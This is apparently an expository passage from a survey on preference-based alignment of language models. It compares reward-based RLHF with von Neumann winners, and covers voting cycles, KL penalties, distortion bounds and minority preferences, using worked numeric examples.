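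Restrictions like these are common in practice. A model of limited size can't tune its answer to every prompt, so improving one kind of answer may make another worse. In other settings the environment is random, and choosing an action only sets the probability of each outcome. Wang and colleagues describe a case with three outcomes, where raters always prefer the first to the second and the second to the third. One action is a gamble that leads to the first or third outcome with equal probability. The other is safe and always leads to the second. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these preferences and give the safe action the higher expected reward. Rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5 fit them equally well but give the gamble the higher expected reward, so no number of comparisons between outcomes can settle which action is better by that measure. Each action wins half the time against the other, so every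 mixture of the two is a von Neumann winner.

A correct ranking of answers is enough to pick the best one from a list, but not to choose between policies that each give a range of answers. In the two-model example, lowering the top reward from 10 to 2 would leave the ranking unchanged but reduce the second model's expected reward from 3 to 0.6. This limits the argument in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly.

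### What a KL penalty does to the equivalence

Most training adds a KL penalty for diverging from a reference policy, usually the starting model. Munos and colleagues point out that this penalty can act as a soft version of a restricted class, because it penalizes moving away from some mixtures of answers. As a result, reward maximization and the preference game are no longer equivalent, even if all three premises hold.

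Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, compare two penalized objectives. One is expected reward, and the other is the probability of beating a fixed comparison policy. With a penalty of strength τ and a reference policy π_ref, the best policy for the penalized reward is

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/τ)

For the penalized win probability, the chance that a beats the comparison policy replaces r(a). In the game that Munos and colleagues study, the opponent at equilibrium is the policy itself, which gives

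π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(P(a over π)/τ)

If the first premise holds, both formulas favor answers in the same order, since a higher reward means a higher win rate against any opponent, but they differ in how strongly they favor the better ones. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, 90% of raters prefer the first, and τ = 1. The reward difference is log 9, so the policy with the penalized reward gives the first answer 90% of the time. The two answers' win rates against any opponent differ by only 0.4, so the policy in the penalized game gives the first answer about 60% of the time.

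The two policies differ most when all raters agree. The Bradley–Terry reward difference is then infinite, and Azar and colleagues note that the penalty has no effect at any strength, so the policy trained on that reward never gives the worse answer. In the penalized game with τ = 1, the policy still gives it about 38% of the time. A weaker penalty brings the two policies closer. With τ = 0.1 and 90% agreement, the game's policy gives the better answer 98% of the time, and as τ approaches zero both policies converge on always giving it.

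### Whether the collapse is good news

The collapse arguably counts in favor of the von Neumann winner, because a new criterion for "best" should agree with the old one wherever the old one clearly works. If raters share a reward and nothing restricts the policy, the von Neumann winner maximizes that reward without anyone having to estimate it or assume a particular F. If there is no such reward, a von Neumann winner still exists. Wang and colleagues call it a natural generalization of the optimal policy for this reason.

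If cycles are rare, computing a von Neumann winner may mostly recover a Condorcet winner that simpler methods could have found. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) proposes Best-of-Nash, which draws a batch of answers from a language model, uses a learned preference model to compare every pair, and computes a von Neumann winner of the resulting table. On a summarization dataset, with another language model as judge, batches of 64 raised the win rate against the dataset's reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5%. That gain is over the starting model, so it doesn't show whether Best-of-Nash beats a simpler rule such as Best-of-N, which returns the answer with the highest score from a reward model.

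Preference-based selection is more general than reward-based selection, but it requires more evaluations. A batch of 64 answers needs 2,016 pairwise comparisons, compared with 64 reward scores. Hosseini and colleagues prove that preference-based selection is also more sensitive to answers the starting model rarely produces. Its worst-case shortfall grows in direct proportion to a measure of how poorly the model covers the possible answers, whereas the shortfall for reward-based selection grows only with the square root of a milder measure.

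Without cycles, there is usually nothing to randomize over, but a fitted reward can still favor a different answer from the von Neumann winner. In the 50/5/45 population, which has no cycle, the von Neumann winner chooses A and the fitted reward favors B. It is debatable which choice is better. A is the favorite of 55% of raters and the last choice of the other 45%, while B is first or second for 95%. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broadly acceptable answers over answers with a narrower majority behind them, and anyone who wants that from a language model will prefer B.

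## Why the winner may have to randomize over answers

Leaving ties aside, a von Neumann winner must choose its answer at random whenever there is no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues show that it then chooses among at least three answers, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers.

### Before and after the draw

The guarantee holds on average over the winner's random draw, so it does not protect against a rival that sees the drawn answer before choosing its own. In the 40/35/25 population, such a rival can respond as follows.

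| Winner draws | Probability | Rival's best reply | Raters who prefer the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | C | 60% |
| B | 20% | A | 65% |
| C | 30% | B | 75% |

The rival wins 0.5 × 60% + 0.2 × 65% + 0.3 × 75% = 65.5% of the time. Always answering A would do better against this rival, losing only 60% of the time. The mixture is the best defense against a rival that answers at the same time, such as a competitor's model given the same prompt, but a poor one against an editor who reads the answer and then looks for an improvement.

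The number of people who share one draw also matters. An election holds its lottery once, and the result applies to everyone. In the 40/35/25 population, whichever answer is drawn, at least 60% of the voters would prefer one particular alternative to it. A language model can draw again for each user, so over many users its win rate against a fixed rival settles near the guaranteed average. A provider that draws one answer and stores it for everyone who asks the same question has the same problem as the election.

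The method used to generate text can also remove the randomness. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and greedy decoding always picks the most likely one. If each answer is a single token, a model with exactly the right probabilities for the 40/35/25 population will then always answer A and lose to C 60% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 has a smaller effect. It squares the probabilities and rescales them to 66% for A, 11% for B and 24% for C, which lowers the win rate against a rival that always answers C from 50% to 46%.

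The most likely text may not even be the safest fixed answer. Suppose the model splits A's probability equally between two phrasings that raters like equally well. Each phrasing then has a probability of 0.25, so C, with 0.3, becomes the most likely single text, even though it loses to B 75% of the time.

### Letting a second answer respond to the first

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) trains two policies in a sequential game, which economists call a Stackelberg game. The Leader answers the prompt. The Follower sees both the prompt and that answer, then tries to write an alternative that raters would prefer. Training pushes the Leader toward answers that hold up well against the Follower's best reply.

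Since the Follower sees the actual answer, the Leader gains nothing by randomizing. Without a KL penalty, the game always has a solution in which both policies are deterministic. In the 40/35/25 population, the Leader always answers A because its worst defeat is the smallest. The Follower replies to A with C, to C with B, and to B with A. The Leader therefore chooses the same answer as the deterministic "minimax" voting rule, but anyone who dislikes that answer can get a second one.

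Randomizing helps users who can ask again. Pásztor and colleagues calculate this benefit for three equal groups. The table shows it for the 40/35/25 population, as the chance that a random user has seen their favorite answer after one, two or three attempts.

| Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, then Follower | 40% | 65% | 100% |
| Independent draws from the von Neumann winner | 34.5% | 55.4% | 68.5% |

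Some of this advantage comes from never repeating an answer. A system that drew from the von Neumann winner without repeats would also reach 100% on the third attempt.

In their main experiment, Pásztor and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and used a preference model built from human ratings to compare answers. The Leader's answer beat that of a policy trained with Nash-MD-PG, an NLHF algorithm, about 50% of the time. The Follower's answer beat the Nash policy's 59.4% of the time. An exact von Neumann winner could not lose to the Follower by that much, because the Follower had seen only its own Leader's answer and not the Nash policy's. The trained Nash policy therefore fell short of an exact von Neumann winner.

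When the Follower did see the Nash policy's answer, it won 60.0% of the time, hardly more than when it didn't. Most of its advantage probably came from writing better answers in general, and little from exploiting a cycle. In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the Follower's second attempts won more comparisons than the Leader's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an AI judge (44.6% against 35.0%, after a correction for length), but they were less accurate at following checkable instructions (61.9% against 71.7%).

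*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses the same order of play for another purpose. It trains a Follower to find an alternative about which several preference models disagree, while the Leader tries to give answers that leave little room for disagreement. The resulting comparisons are candidates for human raters to check. Seeing the first answer helps the Follower expose errors in the judge, whichever answer is better.

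### Drawing one policy or randomizing at each step

As in the loaded dice example, a single policy that randomizes as it goes can usually replace a distribution over several policies. Swamy and colleagues construct this policy by giving each trajectory its average probability under the distribution. This is simple for one answer to one prompt, but in a task with several steps, the single policy may need to remember what it has already done.

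Suppose a task has two steps, and at each one the system goes left or right. One policy goes left twice, the other goes right twice, and the winner draws each with probability one half. A policy that tosses a fresh coin at every step doesn't reproduce this mixture. Half the time it goes left once and right once, which neither original policy does and which raters may dislike. A single policy can reproduce the mixture by tossing a coin at the first step and repeating that move at the second.

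The general rule is to mix the original policies at each step, weighting each by its initial probability times the probability that it would have made the choices so far. Wang and colleagues distinguish "general" policies, which can use the whole history, from "Markov" policies, which see only the current state. A general policy can always follow this rule, but a Markov policy can do so only if the current state carries enough information about the earlier choices.

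A language model reads its own earlier tokens, so it can in principle imitate a mixture of several models. But averaging two models' next-token probabilities with fixed weights is not enough, because that is equivalent to tossing a new coin at each token to decide which model writes it. The resulting text could begin with one model's recommendation and end with the other's reasons against it.

The distinction also affects what training returns. The theoretical version of Swamy and colleagues' algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization, returns a mixture that draws one of the policies produced during training for each trajectory. The practical version returns only the checkpoint that performs best on validation data.

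Their experiment with a simulated four-legged robot shows why this could matter. They made every final position lose to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, positions farther from the center won. Over training, the robot's final positions covered full circles, as the von Neumann winner requires, but much of the variation was between checkpoints. A checkpoint that always ended in the same place would lose to one that ended a slice ahead.

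### How much mixing occurs

In a simpler test, Swamy and colleagues combined three groups, each with consistent preferences over three options, in various proportions. Their algorithm learned the winner's probabilities almost exactly. The comparison method, which learned a reward, typically ended up choosing a single option.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they asked a language model, Gemma 2 2B, for its favorite color. They generated 2,048 comparisons from three equal groups whose rankings of red, green and blue formed a cycle. Self-play training produced each color about 33% of the time, while standard RLHF produced green every time. The even split evidently reflected the comparisons and not a failure to learn, because the same method gave nearly all the probability to the Condorcet winner in another population. These experiments show that training can find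 the right mixture among three short answers, but they provide little evidence about mixing over long texts.

The mixture need not include many more options as the number available grows. In the search-engine data described earlier, most winners put weight on one or three rankers, and fewer than 0.03% put weight on five. But Dudík and colleagues found that Condorcet winners rapidly became less common as the number of rankers grew. Together, these results suggest that when no single ranker beat all the others, there was usually a small cycle at the top. Real users may disagree in more complicated ways than the study's simulated ones.

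### How often majorities form cycles

Whether a winner must mix depends on how often there is no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues analyze this under the Luce model, in which each answer has a positive weight and each rater builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining answers with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the chance that a panel of m raters has a Condorcet winner among n answers shrinks roughly as

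n^−(m/⌈m/2⌉ − 1)

where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. With three raters this is about 1/√n, so a hundred times as many answers makes a Condorcet winner about ten times less likely. With a large panel it is close to 1/n.

The result applies to small panels of raters, not to the whole population. Under the Luce model, a random rater prefers a to b with probability w(a)/(w(a) + w(b)), where w is an answer's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the population's majorities follow the weights and never form a cycle. The cycles in the theorem arise because a panel is a small sample. An engineer who collects a few rankings of many answers should expect to find cycles even if the population has none.

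Human votes depart from the Bradley–Terry model. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyzes 15,001 decisive votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. It tests whether the voting odds are consistent around loops of models, as Bradley–Terry requires. Only about 0.8% of datasets simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model were as inconsistent as the real one. This is good evidence of a cyclic component, but the test doesn't count majority cycles. With enough votes, the 50/5/45 population would fail the same test even though it has a Condorcet winner. The votes also compare models across many prompts, not answers to a single prompt.

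Pásztor and colleagues compared 20 answers to each prompt in pairs, counting each of five learned scores as one vote. The scores favored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, low complexity and low verbosity. For 57% of the prompts, the majority preferences contained a cycle. Each score ranks the answers consistently, so the cycles came from combining the scores. Some of the disagreement between scores was probably error, since three of them predicted the human ratings with only 59% to 61% accuracy. A cycle among some of the 20 answers also doesn't rule out a Condorcet winner, because another answer could still beat all the rest.

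*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles among language models in 51 of 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The voters were metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length, and a subject counted as cyclic if any three of six metrics produced a cycle. Six metrics give 20 possible sets of three, which makes cycles easy to find. The result shows how readily conflicting criteria can produce cycles, but it doesn't measure how often people's preferences do.

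For AI judges, cycles partly reflect weak judgment. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found more cycles when the compared models were close in quality, and more with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge than with GPT-4-Turbo. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and found that their frequency also depended on the judging method. These judges are several generations old, but newer evidence is consistent with these results. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models between a model's capability and the probability of a cycle in its choices on questions from Quora.

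Some of these cycles come from position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. A judge that always picks the first answer will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A if it sees the pairs in those orders. When *AI Revealed Preferences* excludes the models with the strongest bias, the correlation weakens to −0.60.

None of these measurements estimates how often a large human population lacks a Condorcet winner among the answers to a single prompt. That frequency would show how often a von Neumann winner needs to randomize.

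### Whether a random answer is acceptable

The main argument for mixing is that a fixed choice within a cycle can be arbitrary. Swamy and colleagues point out that a tiny difference in learned rewards can completely change which answer a policy gives, and that this difference often comes from noise in the data. In the color experiment, nothing in the population favored green. With three equal groups in a cycle, no rule that treats the answers alike could pick just one.

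The argument for randomizing is weaker when the groups differ in size. In the 40/35/25 population, Borda and the deterministic rule that picks the answer with the mildest worst defeat each give a definite answer, so the choice needn't depend on noise. But no fixed answer can match the mixture's guarantee of at least an even chance against any other answer. That guarantee doesn't establish whether mixing also serves minorities.

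Pásztor and colleagues note that randomness can be undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical. In the 40/35/25 population, two answers drawn independently from the winner differ 62% of the time. That might be harmless for a poem, but it would be hard to defend if the question were whether someone qualifies for a benefit.

A provider can draw an answer once for each user and reuse it whenever that user repeats the question, which avoids conflicting answers. Drawing a whole policy for each user also helps keep answers to related questions compatible. The average guarantee still holds as long as the draw is independent of the user's preferences. However, different users will still get different answers, so a deterministic rule may be preferable where equal treatment matters, despite its weaker guarantee.

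*Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) seeks a maximal lottery that depends on what the system knows about the user. It assumes that each person has definite preferences and that the apparent randomness arises because the system can't tell people apart. If the system could identify the three groups in the 40/35/25 population, it would give each group its favorite answer and would have no reason to randomize. With less information, it might still randomize to some extent.

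Another objection is that many cycles are noise, so a policy that mixes because of them reproduces mistakes. *ELSPR* (2025) takes this view of AI judges and filters inconsistent comparisons out of their training data. That makes sense for cycles caused by position bias. But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's cycles need not be arbitrary, because its repeated choices can mix several orderings that are each consistent. If so, a single judge can produce a cycle the same way the three groups in the 40/35/25 population do, and filtering it out would hide a real conflict between criteria.

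Mixing because of a false cycle also lowers the win rate only slightly if the measurement errors are small. If every measured margin is within 0.04 of the true one, the winner computed from the measured table still beats any rival at least 48% of the time. Consistency can suffer much more, since users may get three different answers even though one of them is slightly better.

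## What the winner ignores about how much better an answer is

A margin measures how many more raters prefer one answer than prefer the other, not how much better they think it is. Someone who finds A slightly clearer than B casts one vote, and so does someone who thinks B could get a patient hurt. Votes therefore carry little information about how strongly each rater feels, and "a strong preference" can confusingly mean either a large margin or an intense feeling. A von Neumann winner often doesn't depend on the size of the margin either, only on which answer in each pair the majority prefers.

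### When the size of a majority matters

If one answer beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), the von Neumann winner always gives it, whether its majorities are 51% or 99%. The size of the majorities matters only when there is no Condorcet winner. In a three-answer cycle, for example, the probability of giving each answer is proportional to the margin between the other two.

The winner policy can change abruptly when a cycle gives way to a Condorcet winner. In the 40/35/25 population, 60% of raters prefer C to A. If that share fell to 50.1% and the other two comparisons stayed the same, there would still be a cycle, and the policy would give A about 62% of the time, C about 37% and B almost never. At 49.9%, A would be the Condorcet winner, so the policy would always give A. Users would get a very different policy, but win rates would hardly change, because even at 50.1%, always answering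 A would lose to C by only 50.1% to 49.9%.

### The same votes with different utilities

Suppose each rater has a utility for each answer, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (ideal). The table shows two versions of the 50/5/45 population that differ only in how much the largest group likes B, its second choice.

| Answer | 50% who rank A, B, C | 5% who rank A, C, B | 45% who rank B, C, A | Average utility |
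|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| B, close second | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0.925 |
| B, distant second | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.475 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If raters always vote for the answer with the higher utility, both versions produce the same votes, and the von Neumann winner always answers A. That choice gives up 0.375 of average utility when B is a close second, but it is the better choice when B is a distant second. B has the higher average utility once the largest group's utility for it passes 0.2, and collecting more votes can't reveal whether it does. The Borda rule has the same problem, since it chooses B in both versions.

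### What noisy votes reveal

Real raters are less consistent, and their inconsistency helps. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each rater an individual Bradley–Terry model, with the rater's utilities u, multiplied by a factor β, in place of the rewards. They call β the temperature, and it sets how reliably people choose the answer they like better. At β = 5, a rater chooses an ideal answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time.

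At that value, the two versions of the 50/5/45 population no longer produce the same votes. When B is a close second, people in the largest group choose A only 56% of the time, so most of their votes cancel out. Overall, A gets 33% against B, and the winner always answers B. When B is a distant second, A gets 55% and the winner always answers A. In each case, the winner's answer maximizes average utility.

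Votes only partially reflect how strongly raters prefer an answer, because the logistic curve flattens. At β = 5, a utility gap of 0.95 is 19 times as large as a gap of 0.05, but the rater's margin is only about 8 times as large. The problem gets worse as raters become more decisive. At β = 50, the largest group, which only slightly prefers A to B, chooses A 92% of the time. A then beats B with 51% of all votes, so the winner is again A, even though its average utility is much lower.

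### How much average utility the winner can lose

Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method delivers. A distortion of 2 means the method always secures at least half of the best achievable average. Social choice theorists first studied distortion for voters who always choose the candidate they like better. Gölz and colleagues note that in this setting every rule that elects Condorcet winners has infinite distortion, because a bare majority that is nearly indifferent can outvote a minority that cares a great deal.

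With Bradley–Terry raters the distortion is finite, but some loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. This limit is about 2.53 at β = 5, even with unlimited raters.

The proof constructs a population whose votes contain no information. At β = 5, suppose 19.9% of raters give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The other 80.1% give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.1. Each supporter is nearly certain to vote for the special answer, while each opponent votes against it only 62% of the time. These effects balance, and every pair of answers splits exactly 50–50. The special answer's average utility is 0.199 and every other answer's is 0.080, a ratio of about 2.5. A method that uses only these votes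 can't identify the special answer, so with many answers it will nearly always miss it. Making the 0.1 smaller, and the minority smaller to match, brings the ratio up to the limit.

Without a KL penalty, NLHF targets the von Neumann winner, and Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion equals this limit. Their proof uses the even-chance guarantee directly. Let U be a policy's average utility. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. Let s be its average slope between 0 and β, which is about 0.099 at β = 5.

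1. A rater's chance of preferring a to b exceeds one half by at most β·(u(a)/4 − s·u(b)). If the rater likes a better, the excess grows with a slope of at most 1/4. If the rater likes b better, the shortfall grows with a slope of at least s.
2. Averaging over raters and over both policies' draws gives P(π over ρ) − 1/2 ≤ β·(U(π)/4 − s·U(ρ)).
3. Let π be the von Neumann winner and ρ the policy with the highest average utility. Nobody knows which policy that is, but the winner has at least an even chance against every rival, including this one. The left side is therefore at least zero.
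4. So U(ρ)/U(π) ≤ 1/(4s), which is the same expression as the limit above.

The table shows how the bound changes with β. Its last column gives an upper bound that Gölz and colleagues prove for RLHF without a KL penalty.

| β | Chance of choosing an ideal answer over a worthless one | Winner's distortion, also the limit for any method | Share of the best average utility guaranteed | Upper bound for RLHF |
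|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues suggest that people might choose their least favorite answer over their favorite 1% of the time. This corresponds to β ≈ 4.60 and a distortion of about 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. At that distortion, the winner can deliver as little as 43% of the achievable average, though the population that causes this loss is contrived. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) reports that, in simulations based on people's coffee ratings with β = 4, an NLHF method had an average distortion of 1.27 for the group it served worst. The theoretical limit for the whole population at β = 4 is about 2.07.

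### Why reward-based training can lose more

Without a KL penalty, RLHF chooses the answer with the highest Borda score. That score compares an answer with an average opponent, not with the utility-maximizing answer, so the proof for RLHF needs the slope argument twice, which squares the bound. The true worst case may be lower than this squared bound, but Gölz and colleagues show that it is always above the winner's and at least about β when β is large. Because Chatbot Arena ranks language models by fitting the same kind of Bradley–Terry model, they warn that its top model could be about β times less useful on average than another model on the list.

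A limit on KL divergence can make RLHF much worse. Suppose there are three answers and β = 5. For 97% of raters, c is worth 1, a is worth 0.2 and b is worth 0. For the other 3%, b is worth 1 and a and c are worth 0. The best answer is c, but suppose the reference policy almost never gives it and the KL limit prevents training from changing that. That leaves a, with an average utility of 0.194, and b, with 0.03. Raters prefer a to b 71% of the time.

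RLHF can still choose b. If c is 200 times as likely as a or b to appear in a comparison, the fitted rewards depend mostly on results against c. Because of its few supporters, b beats c 3.6% of the time, while a beats c 3.2% of the time. So b gets the higher reward, and training moves toward b even though its average utility is less than a sixth of a's. At β = 10, in a similar population with 0.02% of raters in the minority, a's average utility is about 500 times b's. Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can grow exponentially with β, and that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently.

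NLHF avoids this problem because its game compares a with b directly. Its distortion bound is the same for any reference policy and KL limit, as long as the benchmark is the best policy within that limit. The result also covers the more common version with a KL penalty, where the benchmark is the best policy that diverges no further from the reference than the trained policy does.

### How much of the loss comes from the data

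These results help defend the von Neumann winner, because most of the possible loss comes from the votes and not from how the winner combines them. No other method can offer a better worst-case guarantee from one vote per rater. Halpern and colleagues show that the problem arises even with two answers. Unless vote probabilities depend linearly on utility differences, two populations can have identical vote shares but different average utilities.

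The reply has limits, because the method with the best worst case may not be the best for a particular population. At β = 50, with B a close second in the 50/5/45 population, RLHF answers B and delivers 0.925, while the winner answers A and delivers 0.55. A designer with good reason to expect many close seconds could therefore sensibly prefer a Borda-like rule, but would need evidence beyond the votes to expect them.

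Average utility is also a debatable target. It assumes a utility of 1 means the same for everyone, and some people will think votes should count equally however strongly the voters feel. Even those who accept the scale may care how utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would choose the first. One comparison per rater can't support that choice either, because the result is a tie both when everyone is indifferent and when raters split evenly between strong opposing preferences.

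### Asking each rater more than once

If one person compares the same two answers many times, the frequencies reveal how much that person prefers one of them. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many repeats are necessary to rank options by average utility. If a rater prefers a to b with probability p, the rater's utility gap is

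(1/β) · [(p − (1−p)) + (p² − (1−p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1−p)³)/3 + …]

The first term in the brackets is 2p − 1, the rater's own margin. One comparison can estimate only this margin. The second term is half the margin, so a second comparison of the same pair adds nothing new to this estimate, but a third does. The later terms need longer runs of comparisons, since p³ is the chance that a wins three in a row.

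Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must get right, and that no method can improve on this rate. The obvious approach of fitting each rater's utilities separately and averaging them can need about 1/Δ² repeats because the fitted values are biased. One of their better methods stops after a random number of comparisons and gives longer runs extra weight to compensate. In synthetic tests with Δ between 0.06 and 0.002, it averaged 1 to 2.24 comparisons per rater and task.

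The remedy may be harder to apply than those averages suggest. The hidden constants depend on β. At β = 5 and Δ = 0.1, the paper's bound on the bias requires a maximum of about 380 repeats, though the random method would rarely reach it. The theory also treats repeated answers as independent, but a person who sees the same pair again may remember their first choice. Many platforms also collect few answers from each person. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

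Asking a rater to compare different pairs avoids the memory problem. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per rater can identify the whole mix of rater types, under conditions on how utilities depend on the answers' features. But the extra data help only if the method uses the information about which votes came from the same person. A von Neumann winner is computed from the pooled votes on each pair, and Gölz and colleagues show that its worst-case distortion stays the same however many comparisons each rater provides.

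### Response times and stated intensity

How long a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they prefer an answer. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites psychological experiments in which people decided faster when their preference was stronger, and reports that combining response times with choices gave better results than choices alone on image-preference benchmarks.

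*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate average utility. It relies on the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold in favor of one option. The evidence drifts at a rate equal to the utility difference, so larger differences usually produce faster choices. Without response times, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. A formula converts each choice and its response time into a number whose expected value is that rater's utility difference. Averaging these numbers recovers the population's average utility difference, even if every rater is anonymous and votes only once. In this model, the distortion falls to 1 as the data grow.

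The strongest assumption is that all raters share the same threshold, meaning they are equally cautious. The evidence from real people is modest. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The estimated preferences had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, where 1 is a perfect match in direction, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 when using choices alone. Those choices involve two amounts and a delay, whereas much of the response time for two long answers will reflect their length and the rater's reading speed. Echenique and colleagues discuss an adjustment for the time people need to take in the options, but standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times.

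*ResponseRank* (2025) considers other signs of intensity, including agreement among raters. Agreement is a risky substitute for intensity because it measures how many raters prefer an answer rather than how strongly they prefer it. In the 50/5/45 population, 95% of raters prefer B to C, but when B is a distant second, more than half of them barely distinguish B from C. Agreement works better when raters share values and differ only through error.

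A more direct method is to ask people how much better one answer is than another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) measures this by their willingness to pay. This gives a numerical scale, but a rich person may offer more than a poor person for the same improvement. People also have a reason to exaggerate if their ratings affect a system they care about.

### Separate criteria and the Blackwell winner

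Another approach is to ask raters about several criteria, such as comfort and speed, instead of one overall verdict. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) uses the answers to define a Blackwell winner. A policy's result in each matchup is a list of win rates, one per criterion. The designer chooses a target set of acceptable lists. For two criteria, the target might be at least 40% on both, or at least 30% on both with a total of at least 90%. The Blackwell winner is the mixture whose worst matchup comes closest to the target set. With one criterion and a target of at least 50%, it is the von Neumann winner.

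Bhatia and colleagues asked 50 people to compare five policies for simulated self-driving cars, both on five criteria and overall. One policy, C, beat the other four overall, so it was the von Neumann winner. The researchers then computed Blackwell winners for two target sets and asked 41 other people to compare them with C. Sixty-six percent of raters preferred one of these mixtures to C, but 71% preferred C to the other.

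This is weak evidence for the method, because the result depended on the target set and the researchers had two chances to beat C. Unlike C, the winning mixture also drew a new policy every 18 time steps, so a single drive could blend several policies. The von Neumann winner's calculation assumes that raters see one policy per drive, so it excluded such blends. If the researchers had entered the successful mixture as a sixth policy, C would not have been the winner.

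The amount of data needed is moderate because the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of criteria. Choosing the target set is harder, and Bhatia and colleagues leave that to the designer. Separate criteria can show that people dislike a policy because it feels unsafe, but not how much each person dislikes it, since every criterion still records only a vote.

### Penalizing uneven results

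*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) keeps the preference game but changes its payoff. Ordinary NLHF uses the average win rate, which is the same for an answer that wins 50% of the time against every opponent and one that wins 90% of the time against half of them and 10% against the rest. The paper's risk-sensitive games give extra weight to poor results, using measures from finance such as the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. The same technique can account for variation across prompts or groups of raters.

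The change removes the von Neumann winner's guarantee that it won't lose to any rival on average. In the 40/35/25 population, all three answers tie the winner on average, but A's worst defeat is the mildest. A risk-averse player will favor A, so the original weights no longer balance the three answers. That population has only one von Neumann winner, so any other mixture loses to some rival on average.

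Horwitz and colleagues report consistent gains on safety and no statistically significant drop in preference win rates in their experiments. However, their fast convergence result holds only if the KL penalty is strong enough for the chosen level of risk aversion. Small samples also give biased estimates of many risk measures. More training doesn't remove this bias, so they track it with a second estimate and subtract it.

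Risk-sensitive games help when results are good on average but bad for some prompts, groups or opponents, but they don't recover how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. If raters always vote for the answer with the higher utility, every group votes the same way in both versions of the 50/5/45 population, so a risk-sensitive game has the same solution whether B is worth 0.95 or 0.05 to the largest group.

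## What happens to minority preferences

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and 51% of raters prefer A while 49% prefer B. A is the Condorcet winner, so the von Neumann winner always answers A, and the 49% never get the answer they want. If two in every hundred raters switched from A to B, it would always answer B. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a near-tie like this to criticize the policy for misrepresenting a divided population and for reversing after a tiny shift in opinion. RLHF without a KL penalty behaves the same way.

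A KL penalty makes the outcome less extreme. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and the penalty strength τ is 0.01, the policy that solves the penalized preference game gives A about 73% of the time. But B's 27% share depends on τ and the reference policy as well as on how many people prefer B, and it shrinks toward zero as τ does.

The von Neumann winner can also favor a small group. Suppose 40% of raters rank the answers A, C, B, another 40% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 20% rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B by 60% to 40% because it is the second choice of everyone outside the smallest group, so that group gets its favorite every time. In the 50/5/45 population, by contrast, 45% of people get their last choice every time.

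### When the policy mixes at all

Liu and colleagues present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences without added regularization. But they use "preserve" to mean only that the policy gives more than one answer positive probability. Ties aside, it does so exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Shi and colleagues use the same standard for diversity when they study transformed preference games.

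If more than half of the raters share a favorite, that favorite is the Condorcet winner and the policy always chooses it instead of mixing. Mixing therefore does nothing for a minority that faces a united majority.

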